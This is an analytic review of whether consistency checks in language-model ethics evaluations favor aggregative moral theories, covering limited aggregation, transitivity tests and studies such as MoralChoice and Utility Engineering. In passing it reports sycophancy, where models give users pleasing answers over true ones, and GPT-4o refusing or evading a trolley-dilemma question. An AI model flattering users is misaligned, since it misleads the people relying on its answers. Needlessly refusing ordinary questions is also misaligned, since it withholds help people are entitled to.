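# Do consistency checks in language model ethics evaluations favor aggregative moral theories?

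## The moral theories and the checks in question

Language models now give people moral advice, and researchers have built many tests of how well they do it. Most of these tests compare a model's answer with an answer key. A consistency check instead scores how well a model's answers to several questions fit together. For example, evaluators look at whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, or whether it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Although these checks use no answer key, they may not be neutral between moral theories, because they rely on assumptions that some theories reject or limit. Answers based on aggregative theories, on which enough small harms or benefits to many people can outweigh a large one to a few, seem the least likely to fail them.

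Two rescue cases from Tomlin's *On limited aggregation* (2017) show where a bias could enter. In both, you can save either one person from death or a larger group from a lesser harm, which is paralysis in the first case and a mild headache in the second. Suppose an evaluator puts both cases to a model and keeps increasing the size of the group. Someone who always wants the greatest sum of well-being will choose the group in both cases once it is large enough. A defender of limited aggregation will eventually choose the group in the paralysis case, but never in the headache case. Tomlin calls this pair of answers "prima facie inconsistent" and adds that many people accept it. To score the pair, the evaluator must first decide whether a headache differs from paralysis in a way that justifies the different treatment, and defenders of the two theories disagree about that.

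### What the theories hold

In *Population axiology*, Greaves defines the total view, or totalism, as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, and that outcomes with equal totals are equally good. The value of an outcome is therefore the number of people in it times their average well-being, where zero is the point at which a life becomes worth living. For a totalist who acts on this ranking, the headache verdict follows by arithmetic. If death reduces one person's well-being by *d* units and a headache reduces it by *h*, preventing *N* headaches does more good than preventing the death as soon as *N* exceeds *d*/*h*. Such a number exists for any *h* above zero, as long as no loss is infinitely larger than another.

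Totalism is one of several aggregative theories. Averagism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, agrees with totalism whenever the options contain the same number of people. A theory that gives extra weight to the worse off usually still implies that enough headaches can outweigh a more serious harm, but it requires more of them than totalism does.

Limited aggregation is the view that one may add up smaller claims against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size. An influential version, Aggregate Relevant Claims, comes from Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). Each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she is to begin with. A rescuer choosing whom to help ignores every claim that is too weak relative to the strongest claim competing with it, adds up the strengths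 of the remaining claims on each side, and helps the side with the larger total. For example, if the strongest competing claim is to be saved from death, the rescuer counts claims to be spared paralysis but ignores claims to be spared a headache.

Defenders of limited aggregation can give a reason for letting many cases of paralysis, but not many headaches, outweigh a death. Steuwer adopts this reason from Voorhoeve in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*. It is plausibly permissible for a person to save herself from paralysis rather than save a stranger from death, but not to save herself from a headache instead. The headache sufferers therefore cannot complain when a rescuer passes them over, since none of them could have put her own headache first. Critics of the view, including Tomlin, argue that it goes wrong once each group contains people with claims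 of different strengths.

Two other positions also favor saving one life over preventing any number of headaches. On what Tomlin calls anti-aggregation, the rescuer always satisfies the strongest single claim, and so would also save one person from death rather than any number from paralysis. The other position adds everything up but lets the value of preventing headaches level off, so that the total for any number of them stays below the value of a life. Steuwer objects that if the value of preventing every kind of harm levels off in this way, then at some large number *n* it becomes better to save *n* people from a severe disability and one from a headache than to save *n* + 1 from the disability. This objection has force, but both positions rank options in a single order from best to worst, so refusing to trade a life for headaches need not involve any formal irregularity.

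Person-affecting views differ from totalism on whether creating a happy person makes an outcome better. Suppose a couple could have a child with a happy life, and nobody else would be better or worse off for it. For a totalist, the outcome with the child is better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so adding a happy person does not in itself make things better. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favored making people happy but was "neutral about making happy people". The versions Greaves surveys reach this neutrality in different ways. Some, for example, count only the people who exist whichever option one takes, while others hold that outcomes with different populations are not comparable. These views don't settle the headache case, because a person-affecting theorist can add up harms to existing people just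 as a totalist can.

Deontological constraints forbid certain acts however good their results. The standard example is Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five who are dying (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007). A consequentialist, who judges whether an act is right by its results, has to approve if nothing else is at stake, while a deontologist refuses. Constraints are also compatible with adding up harms. Tomlin points out that someone may hold that we ought to prevent enough headaches rather than save one person, and still deny that we may kill that person to prevent them. A model's refusal to operate in Transplant is therefore little evidence of whether it aggregates.

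### Ranking outcomes and choosing between them

A moral theory can be orderly about which outcomes are better but not about what one ought to do, or the reverse. Philosophers call a ranking of outcomes an axiology. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory needs one, including theories with constraints, though a few philosophers disagree. The property at issue is transitivity, which means that whenever one outcome beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.

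Limited aggregation comes in both forms. Larry Temkin's version concerns which outcomes are better, while those of Voorhoeve, T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm concern whom one ought to save. Tomlin thinks this difference matters a great deal when critics accuse the view of intransitivity. Temkin's version requires denying that "better than" is transitive, which Tomlin considers a significant drawback. Defenders of the other form need only deny that "ought to be chosen over" is transitive across different pairs of options, and Tomlin thinks nobody should have expected it to be.

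He argues that even utilitarians, who want to maximize total happiness, get cycles of this sort. Someone must give a prize to one of three candidates, and only two are in the running at a time. For illustration, suppose the public gains 3 units of happiness if A wins, 2 if B wins and 1 if C wins, but C loses 5 units if beaten by A in particular. The utilitarian picks A over B (3 against 2) and B over C (2 against 1), but picks C over A, because a win for A now yields 3 minus 5, or −2, against 1 for C. The choices form a cycle even though each one maximizes total happiness.

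A utilitarian can reply that "A wins and C is crushed" is a different option from "A wins against B", and that the cycle disappears once the options are properly described. Tomlin accepts this reply but observes that a defender of limited aggregation can make it too, by counting "prevent headaches while someone dies" as a different option from "prevent headaches while someone is injured". The dispute is then about which differences between situations are morally relevant, not about transitivity. Some difficulty remains, however. When pairwise verdicts form a cycle, it is hard to say which option one may choose when all of them are available, as Mann (2022) stresses in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*.

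The wording of a test question therefore matters a good deal. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had models pick the morally worse of two violations, which calls for a ranking of acts rather than outcomes. Their illustration, however, is closer to a choice. They imagine a model that selects military targets, and they treat a cycle in its judgments as proof that it could not have been picking the target that avoids the worse violation. That inference needs a further premise if whether a target is the worse one depends on the alternative, as defenders of limited aggregation hold about claims to rescue.

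### Four families of check

Same-answer checks reword a question without changing its meaning, or reorder its options, and measure how often the model's answer stays the same. Transitivity checks look for cycles, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Completeness requires that, of any two options, one ranks above the other or the two are exactly equal. Evaluators impose it through forced choice, where the model must pick one of two options. Scope-sensitivity checks reward a model for responding more strongly when more individuals are affected or the harm is more severe, sometimes using a scoring rubric.

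One experiment often involves several of these checks. The experiments in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) included dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a well-known study of whom a self-driving car should spare. The model had to name the person to sacrifice in every possible pair, with each pair presented in both orders and under several rewordings. Transitivity and completeness are also linked mathematically. Wasson and colleagues note that if a ranking has both properties, each option can be given a number so that the worse option always has the higher one. Transitivity alone does not guarantee this, but when a model has no way to decline a comparison, the format itself ensures completeness.

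### Why evaluators turn to consistency

Evaluators like these checks because answer keys are scarce in ethics. *SaGE* (2024), which introduced a measure of moral consistency and a collection of 50,000 moral questions, argues that consistency becomes crucial to a model's reliability where people disagree on the right answer.

The fullest argument comes from Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. In 52 of them the researchers compared the model's judgments with some reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. In 28 they assessed consistency across similar scenarios or repeated queries, and in only 10 did they ask whether a verdict was reasonable, that is, within acceptable moral bounds. (Some papers did more than one of these.)

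Snoswell and colleagues think the field has this backwards. They argue that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity. Making an answer key therefore requires combining the judgments of raters who disagree. Different methods give different keys, with no way to choose among them, and the combined judgments may well be intransitive even if every rater was coherent. They recommend holding models to the standard that members of a pluralistic society hold each other to, which is to be reasonable. A reasonable agent, on their account, reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, is consistent across morally similar situations, and makes reasonable mistakes. Other people can predict and trust such an agent even when they don't share its views.

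It is a good argument against answer keys. As an argument for consistency scores, it depends on what counts as "morally similar". A totalist sees the paralysis case and the headache case as the same problem with different quantities, while a defender of limited aggregation sees two different problems. The demand for adequate reasons would help here, since the defender has reasons to give that a score alone leaves out. But by the survey's count, researchers elicited justifications in only 33 of the 69 papers, and they never investigated whether those justifications grounded the verdicts.

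Some evaluators claim to be neutral between moral theories. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) presents consistency as common ground among the main traditions in ethics, and as separate from the question of which framework a model should adopt. But the only shared requirement it identifies is that moral commitments should not vary arbitrarily across equivalent situations, which supports same-answer checks. It describes "stable preference orderings", the item on its list nearest to transitivity, as central to consequentialism in particular. Wasson and colleagues likewise leave open which ranking a model should have, but they treat having some ranking as a minimal condition for weighing moral values at all. Yet a rescuer who follows Voorhoeve's principle is clearly weighing claims, even though her pairwise choices can form a cycle.

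### Three separate questions

"Do the checks favor aggregation?" runs together questions that call for different evidence.

One can work out whether a check penalizes a particular theory by scoring the theory's verdicts as if a model had produced them. The answer may differ between checks. For instance, anti-aggregation should pass a transitivity check as easily as totalism does, but a rubric that always rewards concern for greater numbers would count against it.

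Only experiments can show whether models that pass the checks give aggregative answers. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models that made the same choice when the two options were swapped also tended to score higher on "utility", a measure of choosing to save a group over an individual. Part of this correlation is mechanical, as the paper notes, because a model whose choice depends on the order will sometimes choose the individual for that reason alone. But consistency does not guarantee high utility, since a model that always saved the individual would be perfectly consistent and have very low utility. The correlation therefore suggests that the more consistent models in that sample leaned toward saving the group, but it does not show why, or that the checks were responsible.

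Training a model on consistency checks could change which moral theory it follows. Snoswell and colleagues want better evaluations partly because developers can train models against them, but training on a check shapes the answers it was meant to measure. Even then, the effect could be slight. Training might make a model steadier in the view it already has, or it might push the model toward whichever view is easiest to apply without mistakes. The definition of a consistency check doesn't determine which will happen.

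## Checks that equivalent questions get the same answer

To run a same-answer check, an evaluator rewords a scenario, reorders its options, and may also change a detail that should make no moral difference. The model answers each variant, ideally several times because its answers are partly random, and the evaluator counts how often the verdict changes.

Counting how often a model's answers match is easy, but someone first has to decide which questions are equivalent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) recommends testing whether a model keeps identifying the same moral considerations "under changes that should not matter morally", but which changes those are depends on the moral theory. The safest changes to test are those that are morally irrelevant under every theory.

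### Option order and wording

MoralChoice, an early survey of models' moral choices, mostly tests changes of this safe kind. It contains 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better (such as whether to stop for a pedestrian), and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither is (such as whether to tell a white lie). In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave the survey to 28 models. They asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in both orders, and sampled five or ten answers to each form. Later researchers have also used MoralChoice to train models for consistency.

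The consistency score is 1 minus the average of KL(*p* ‖ *m*) over the six forms, where *p* is the model's probability of choosing each action under one form and *m* is the average of those probabilities over all the forms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With logarithms to base 2, a model that always picks whichever action comes first scores 0. A model that splits 50/50 under every form scores 1, because indecision doesn't lower the score unless the probabilities also change with the question's form.

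Even in the low-ambiguity scenarios, three small OpenAI models were confident under each question form, but their answers depended on the template and on the order of the actions. GPT-4 and three other commercial models were both confident and consistent, and they agreed closely with one another in the high-ambiguity scenarios. All four strongly preferred refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They also strongly preferred continuing a revolution that would get some people imprisoned or killed but could free many others. It is hard to see a single moral theory behind both preferences.

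No moral theory gives any weight to the order in which options are listed. This is true even of limited aggregation. On Voorhoeve's principle, whether a claim counts depends on which other claims compete with it, but the same claims compete whichever one the evaluator mentions first. When two options are equally good or both permissible, a person may pick whichever is listed first without making a mistake, and an evaluator who forces a choice will record that as an inconsistency. But ties can arise for a totalist too, and they don't justify letting the order decide cases that aren't ties.

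A model can also fail by giving the same answer when it shouldn't. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words or letters so that the meaning changed a lot. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which was changed to "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 (quite immoral) to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely moved, from −3.9 to −3.82. The model also rated closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in almost as harshly as doing the same to an elderly neighbor. A model this insensitive to meaning would do well on a test that only rewarded unchanged answers, so evaluators also need to include changes that should alter the answer.

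### Consistency within one moral theory

*Incoherent by Design?* handles disagreement between theories by holding the theory fixed. It tests whether models stay consistent within deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting. It uses four scenarios and three wordings for each theory, which makes 36 prompts. The wording is meant to suggest the theory without naming it. Three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered every prompt. The researchers used AI agents and human annotators to translate each answer into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. They then looked for conflicts between pairs of answers.

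The study's headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, represents 7 of 9 pairs of answers to one scenario with deontological wording, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Across all scenarios and theories, the study's tables show 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even the 7 of 9 is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because the three wordings of the dementia scenario do not ask the same thing. One asks whether it is right to lie, and the other two ask whether it is right to tell the truth. The translation into logic is another problem. In the study's worked example, Llama's answers were both hedged. One made the rightness of the choice depend on "motivations and consequences", and the other made it depend on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm. The researchers counted this as a conflict because the two statements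 don't fully align, but a person could easily accept both.

A mistaken judgment of equivalence can also count against an aggregative theory, as a library-funding scenario shows. In one utilitarian wording, money for small rural branches would do more good than extra convenience for city users. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use across the city. Llama approved of funding the small branches in reply to the first wording, but in reply to the second it allowed that favoring the busy branches could be justified. The study records this as a contradiction, but a utilitarian who believed each prompt would have good reason to change her answer in this way, because the facts about total benefit had changed. The researchers suggest that shifts in the implied benefits may explain some of the conflicts.

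### Equivalences that only some theories accept

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring the structure of a model's moral judgments before anyone decides which values the model should have. Same-answer checks can come before that decision when they reverse the order of the options, but this is harder when they change how a harm comes about.

The best-known framing problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One program saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain program when it is described as "200 people will be saved", but most choose the gamble when the certain program is described as "400 people will die".

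Someone who judges the programs only by their outcomes must treat the two descriptions as equivalent, since 200 people live and 400 die either way. A deontologist should usually agree. But "400 people will die" leaves open whether the disease kills all of them or the program kills some, perhaps through a dangerous vaccine, and a deontologist cares about that. An evaluator can fix this by stating the cause of death in both versions. The problem is also an odd consistency check because the gamble saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), so someone who wants to maximize the expected number of survivors is indifferent between the programs and may choose either one under either description.

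Extra detail does not help with the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Many deontologists think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, even when the results are the same. If an evaluator replaces "you give the patient a lethal dose" with "you withhold the drug that would save the patient" and expects the same verdict, a consequentialist can pass the check, but these deontologists will fail by applying their theory correctly.

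Such a check favors consequentialism, but not necessarily aggregation. It would favor aggregation in particular only if the evaluator treated two questions as equivalent because their totals match, for example when one involves a single person's death and the other a huge number of minor injuries that add up to the same loss. None of the tests described above treats questions as equivalent for that reason.

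### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Two standard dilemmas show how much these judgments matter. In the trolley case, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to both cases than GPT-4o. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025, and varied the wording. Some prompts only named the dilemma, while others described it in full. Some asked "Should I?" and others asked whether the act was morally permissible.

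The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, which endorse sacrificing one person to save five, out of 100 responses to each prompt.

| Case and model | "Should I?", case named | "Should I?", case described | "Is it morally permissible?", case named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 |
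| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

When both trolley cases were described, GPT-4o always pulled the lever and never pushed. Many deontologists make the same choices, arguing that diverting the trolley kills the one person as a side effect, while pushing uses a person's body as a means. An evaluator who treated the cases as equivalent because one person dies and five live in each would give GPT-4o the worst possible consistency score. o3-mini would score better only because it was more willing to push.

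Giving different answers to "should" and "permissible" questions is also defensible in principle. A deontologist may think that you are allowed to pull the lever but don't have to, and so answer yes to "Is it permissible?" and no to "Should I?". A utilitarian who thinks that we must always do what is best can give that pair of answers only when options tie for best, because otherwise she thinks the best act is the only permissible one. Treating the two questions as equivalent therefore assumes something that this utilitarian accepts but many of her opponents reject.

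GPT-4o's answers to the trolley case, 14% and 99%, probably aren't an example of this position, because the low figure doesn't reflect a belief that pulling the lever is optional. Only 17% of its answers to the original "Should I?" prompt were "no", and the other 69% were refusals or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes these refusals and unclear answers to safety training triggered by a request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that described the case also asked for advice and got "yes" every time.

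One could argue that the refusals have a moral basis, but an adviser's duties would not explain why GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt changed within nine days. Telling a particular person to kill someone is itself an act, and an adviser might decline to do it while judging the killing permissible. Himmelreich considers a similar objection and points out that GPT-4o often discussed the dilemma at length after declining to answer. The same version of the model also answered "yes" to the same prompt 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14.

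The footbridge results are harder to defend. A deontologist who believes in a constraint against killing should answer no to both questions, so she can't endorse GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92%. Someone else might defend the jump by saying that pushing is permissible but not what one should do. But GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" 91% of the time in a version of the trolley question where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, so the model probably wasn't drawing fine moral distinctions.

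The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, have the opposite problem. o3-mini said that one should push 71% of the time when the prompt described the case, but called pushing permissible only 53% of the time when the prompt just named it. For o3, the figures were 43% and 9%. Nearly every moral theory accepts that if you should do something, it is permissible to do it, and no theory's verdict depends on whether a prompt names a dilemma or describes it. A check based on this inference would catch a real fault in these models without assuming that "should" and "permissible" mean the same thing.

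### One model and many moral outlooks

All of this assumes that a model should have one set of moral commitments. Haas and colleagues question that assumption in a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing moral competence, which they define as giving appropriate answers based on morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they want evaluators to ask about the same scenarios in different wordings and formats, and to vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

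They also describe a "problem of pluralism", in which morality can vary substantially across cultures and domains, and suggest that evaluations may have to be specific to a culture. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the roadmap as attributing part of the difficulty to a model's ability to answer from several, possibly incompatible, moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. This may be partly desirable in a model that serves people all over the world. For example, someone who asks what Catholic teaching implies about assisted suicide should not get a utilitarian's answer.

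The consistency requirement then depends on the kind of pluralism. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* lists three kinds from earlier work. Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts whichever viewpoint it is given, and consistency means applying that viewpoint the same way each time. *Incoherent by Design?* set out to test roughly this. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents several perspectives, so an evaluator would check that the same range of views appears however a user words the question.

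Distributional pluralism requires a model's answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. If 60% of people accept an act and 40% reject it, a model that copied this split would give different verdicts 48% of the time when asked about the act twice. A simple count of changed verdicts would make the model look very unreliable, but it would get the maximum MoralChoice score, provided the split was the same under every wording.

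Simple counts therefore favor a model with one fixed default over a model that reflects disagreement. Models already tend toward such a default. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that, where people disagreed strongly, the models relied on a narrower set of values than people did and tended to approximate majority opinion. Himmelreich's related worry about the trolley results is that a uniform utilitarian default could reach very many users who are inclined to defer to it.

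An evaluator who allows answers to vary between users may mistake sycophancy for pluralism. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how training models to match users' beliefs has led to sycophancy, in which a model gives the answer that pleases its user over the true one. A sycophantic model and a pluralistic one can both give a Catholic and a utilitarian different answers about assisted suicide. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to specify in advance which information from a user should change the answer. A request to reason within a tradition plausibly should, but a hint about which answer the user hopes to hear should not.

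## How transitivity is measured in models' moral choices

Unlike a same-answer check, a transitivity check doesn't require anyone to decide which questions are equivalent, because it compares answers to different questions. But it assumes that an option remains the same option whatever the evaluator pairs it with. As Tomlin pointed out, defenders of limited aggregation can dispute that assumption.

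Most of these tests have three steps. First, the evaluator shows the model two options at a time and requires it to choose one. The evaluator then estimates how likely the model is to choose each option, either by asking many times and counting the answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Finally, the evaluator looks for cycles among these probabilities or checks how well a ranking fits them.

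The last step needs a statistical standard. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. Its preferences could be cyclic, or it could be switching between several transitive rankings. Psychologists have developed standards for telling these cases apart in people. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied two of them to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models.

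### Fitting one scale to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model had to choose which of two outcomes it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the share of answers favoring an outcome as the probability of choosing it. They tested only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on pairs that looked close or involved outcomes they had rarely compared.

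They then fitted a random utility model, a statistical model that explains variable choices by giving each option a value that fluctuates. In their version, the value of each outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), independently of the other outcomes. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. If the mean for *x* is one unit higher and the two variances add up to 1, the model prefers *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. With equal means, the probability is 50%.

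This formula gives *x* a probability above 50% exactly when its mean is higher, so the fitted values always form a single ranking. Any cycles in the answers worsen the fit. Mazeika and colleagues measured the fit by predicting a model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, they predicted 92.0% correctly, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit was generally better for more capable models.

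They also directly estimated the probability of a cycle by drawing random triads (sets of three outcomes). It was below 1% for the largest models they tested. If a model decided each pair by a coin flip, the probability would be 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

It is unclear exactly how the researchers counted cycles. The paper refers readers to Appendix C for the method, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the first version and limitations in the conference version. The counting rule can matter a lot. Suppose a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *x* to *z*, each 90% of the time. Using the majority answer for each pair gives no cycle, while multiplying the probabilities of individual answers gives a cycle 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). The conference version reports log probabilities of a cycle of −1.61 for GPT-4o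 and −0.484 for random answers. If these are base-10 logarithms, they correspond to about 2.5% and 33%. The second figure is higher than coin flips should produce, perhaps because of how the researchers treated ties.

Averaging over the two orders in which the options are presented also affects the result. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use "always pick A" to express indifference, and note that averaging over both orders makes the utility model fit much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model were simply biased toward the first option when its preference was weak. The same behavior could also indicate a value gap, where neither option is better but the two are not exactly equal.

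### Three standards for a ranking

Wasson and colleagues asked the model which of two wrongs was morally worse, and tested each order of presentation separately. Each wrong was described in one sentence and violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, a US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty.

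The researchers paired seven principles in all 21 possible ways and wrote out each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 questions. They put these to five models between January and April 2026 and read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" just before it produced its first word. This gives exact probabilities without sampling repeated answers, but it required switching off every model's reasoning.

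Each set of 21 probabilities was tested in three ways. The weak utility model requires a single ranking that the language model follows at least half the time on every pair. The high certainty model raises that threshold to 90%. The general random utility model allows several rankings and requires that drawing one of them at random for each answer could have produced the probabilities.

A mixture of transitive rankings can look like a cycle. Suppose a model draws equally often on the rankings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy*. For each pair, it then has a two-thirds majority answer: *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. An evaluator who uses only these majority answers finds a cycle, although every answer comes from a transitive ranking. A model that represented three moral outlooks in equal proportion could behave like this, and it would pass only the mixture test.

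The mixture test still has content. Any ranking that puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* also puts *x* above *z*, so for every triad the probabilities must satisfy

P(*x* ≻ *y*) + P(*y* ≻ *z*) − P(*x* ≻ *z*) ≤ 1.

With seven options, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the researchers used a computer to check whether some weighted average of all 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the 21 probabilities.

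The table shows how many of its 12 sets each model passed.

| Model | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only a partial and unstable structure, but their results are closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Each set contains 35 triads and fails if even one of them is cyclic. Wasson and colleagues list 39 cycles in 2,100 triads, or just under 2%, and GPT-5.2 had only two in 420. If a model answered at random, only 0.24% of its sets would be free of cycles. The remaining difference may come partly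 from the options being compared. A random triad in *Utility Engineering* can include both an asteroid strike and a kayak, whereas moral violations at the same severity level are much closer together.

The low pass rate on the mixture test also needs careful interpretation. A model that always chose *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, and chose *x* over *z* 95% of the time, would fail because 1 + 1 − 0.95 is more than 1, even though it would be following one ranking almost perfectly. Llama 4 passed the 90% test on one set and the mixture test on none, so it must have narrowly failed the mixture test on that set.

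Reasoning might make models' moral choices more transitive. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues found that models widely violated the standard axioms of rational choice, which include transitivity, but complied substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of moral choices. In a non-moral setting, models can be almost perfectly transitive without reasoning first. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a level of risk. Transitivity was at or near the maximum, although changing an option's position or adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred it. Investments with two numerical attributes are presumably easier to rank than moral wrongs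 such as cruelty to cats and disloyalty to one's country.

### Reversed options and pooled responses

The most troubling result in Wasson and colleagues' study is that reversing the order of the options usually changed a model's ranking or cycles. They compared the two orders for each model at each severity level and found such changes in 26 of 30 comparisons. The changes ranged from slight to drastic. At the highest severity level, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, its fifth and sixth principles. At the fourth level, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second-least bad in the other.

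A model's preference for one answer position can produce a perfect ranking. If an evaluator always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always answered "1" would pass all three tests, and its ranking would match that sequence. The evaluator would have to reverse the pairs to discover that the ranking had nothing to do with morality.

Many evaluators pool responses by averaging a model's answers over prompts before testing them. To test the effect of pooling, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. After pooling, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test after pooling, although it had failed that test on every individual set.

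The mathematics partly explains this. An average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings, so pooling can never turn a set of passes on the mixture test into a failure, but it can turn failures into a pass. On the 50% test, pooling can do both. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which a model follows the ranking *xyz* in one set and *yzx* in another. The average probabilities are 0.55 for *x* over *y*, 0.75 for *y* over *z* and 0.45 for *x* over *z*, a cycle that neither set contained.

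Wasson and colleagues say that the pooled rankings matched none of the rankings in individual sets. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their own table gives GPT-5.2 exactly the pooled ranking at the fourth severity level, in both presentation orders. For GPT-5.2, pooling therefore picked out one of several rankings the model did follow, rather than creating a new one as it did for the other three models.

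Mazeika and colleagues' results also depend on pooling, but only across the two orders of each pair. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model has a stable ranking despite a position bias. It is a poor way to predict the answers users will get, since a user normally asks a question once, with the options in one order.

### Choices under a budget

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) borrowed a different method from economics, where researchers infer people's preferences from what they buy at different prices. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 5, with five statements. These included that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and that it is acceptable to risk harming a few individuals if this will save many lives.

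After one unrestricted round, each model went through 160 rounds in which it had to choose one of 100 combinations of answers, all of which satisfied a budget-like constraint. For example, the five answers might have to add up to 12, with one of them counting double, so raising that answer by one point meant lowering the others by two points in total. The answer that counted double and the end of each scale from which points were counted changed from round to round.

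If a model picks combination *q* when it could have had *r*, its choice reveals that it ranks *q* at least as high as *r*. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out other choices that imply, directly or through a chain, that the model ranks *r* strictly higher. This excludes certain preference cycles. A model satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function could explain all its choices.

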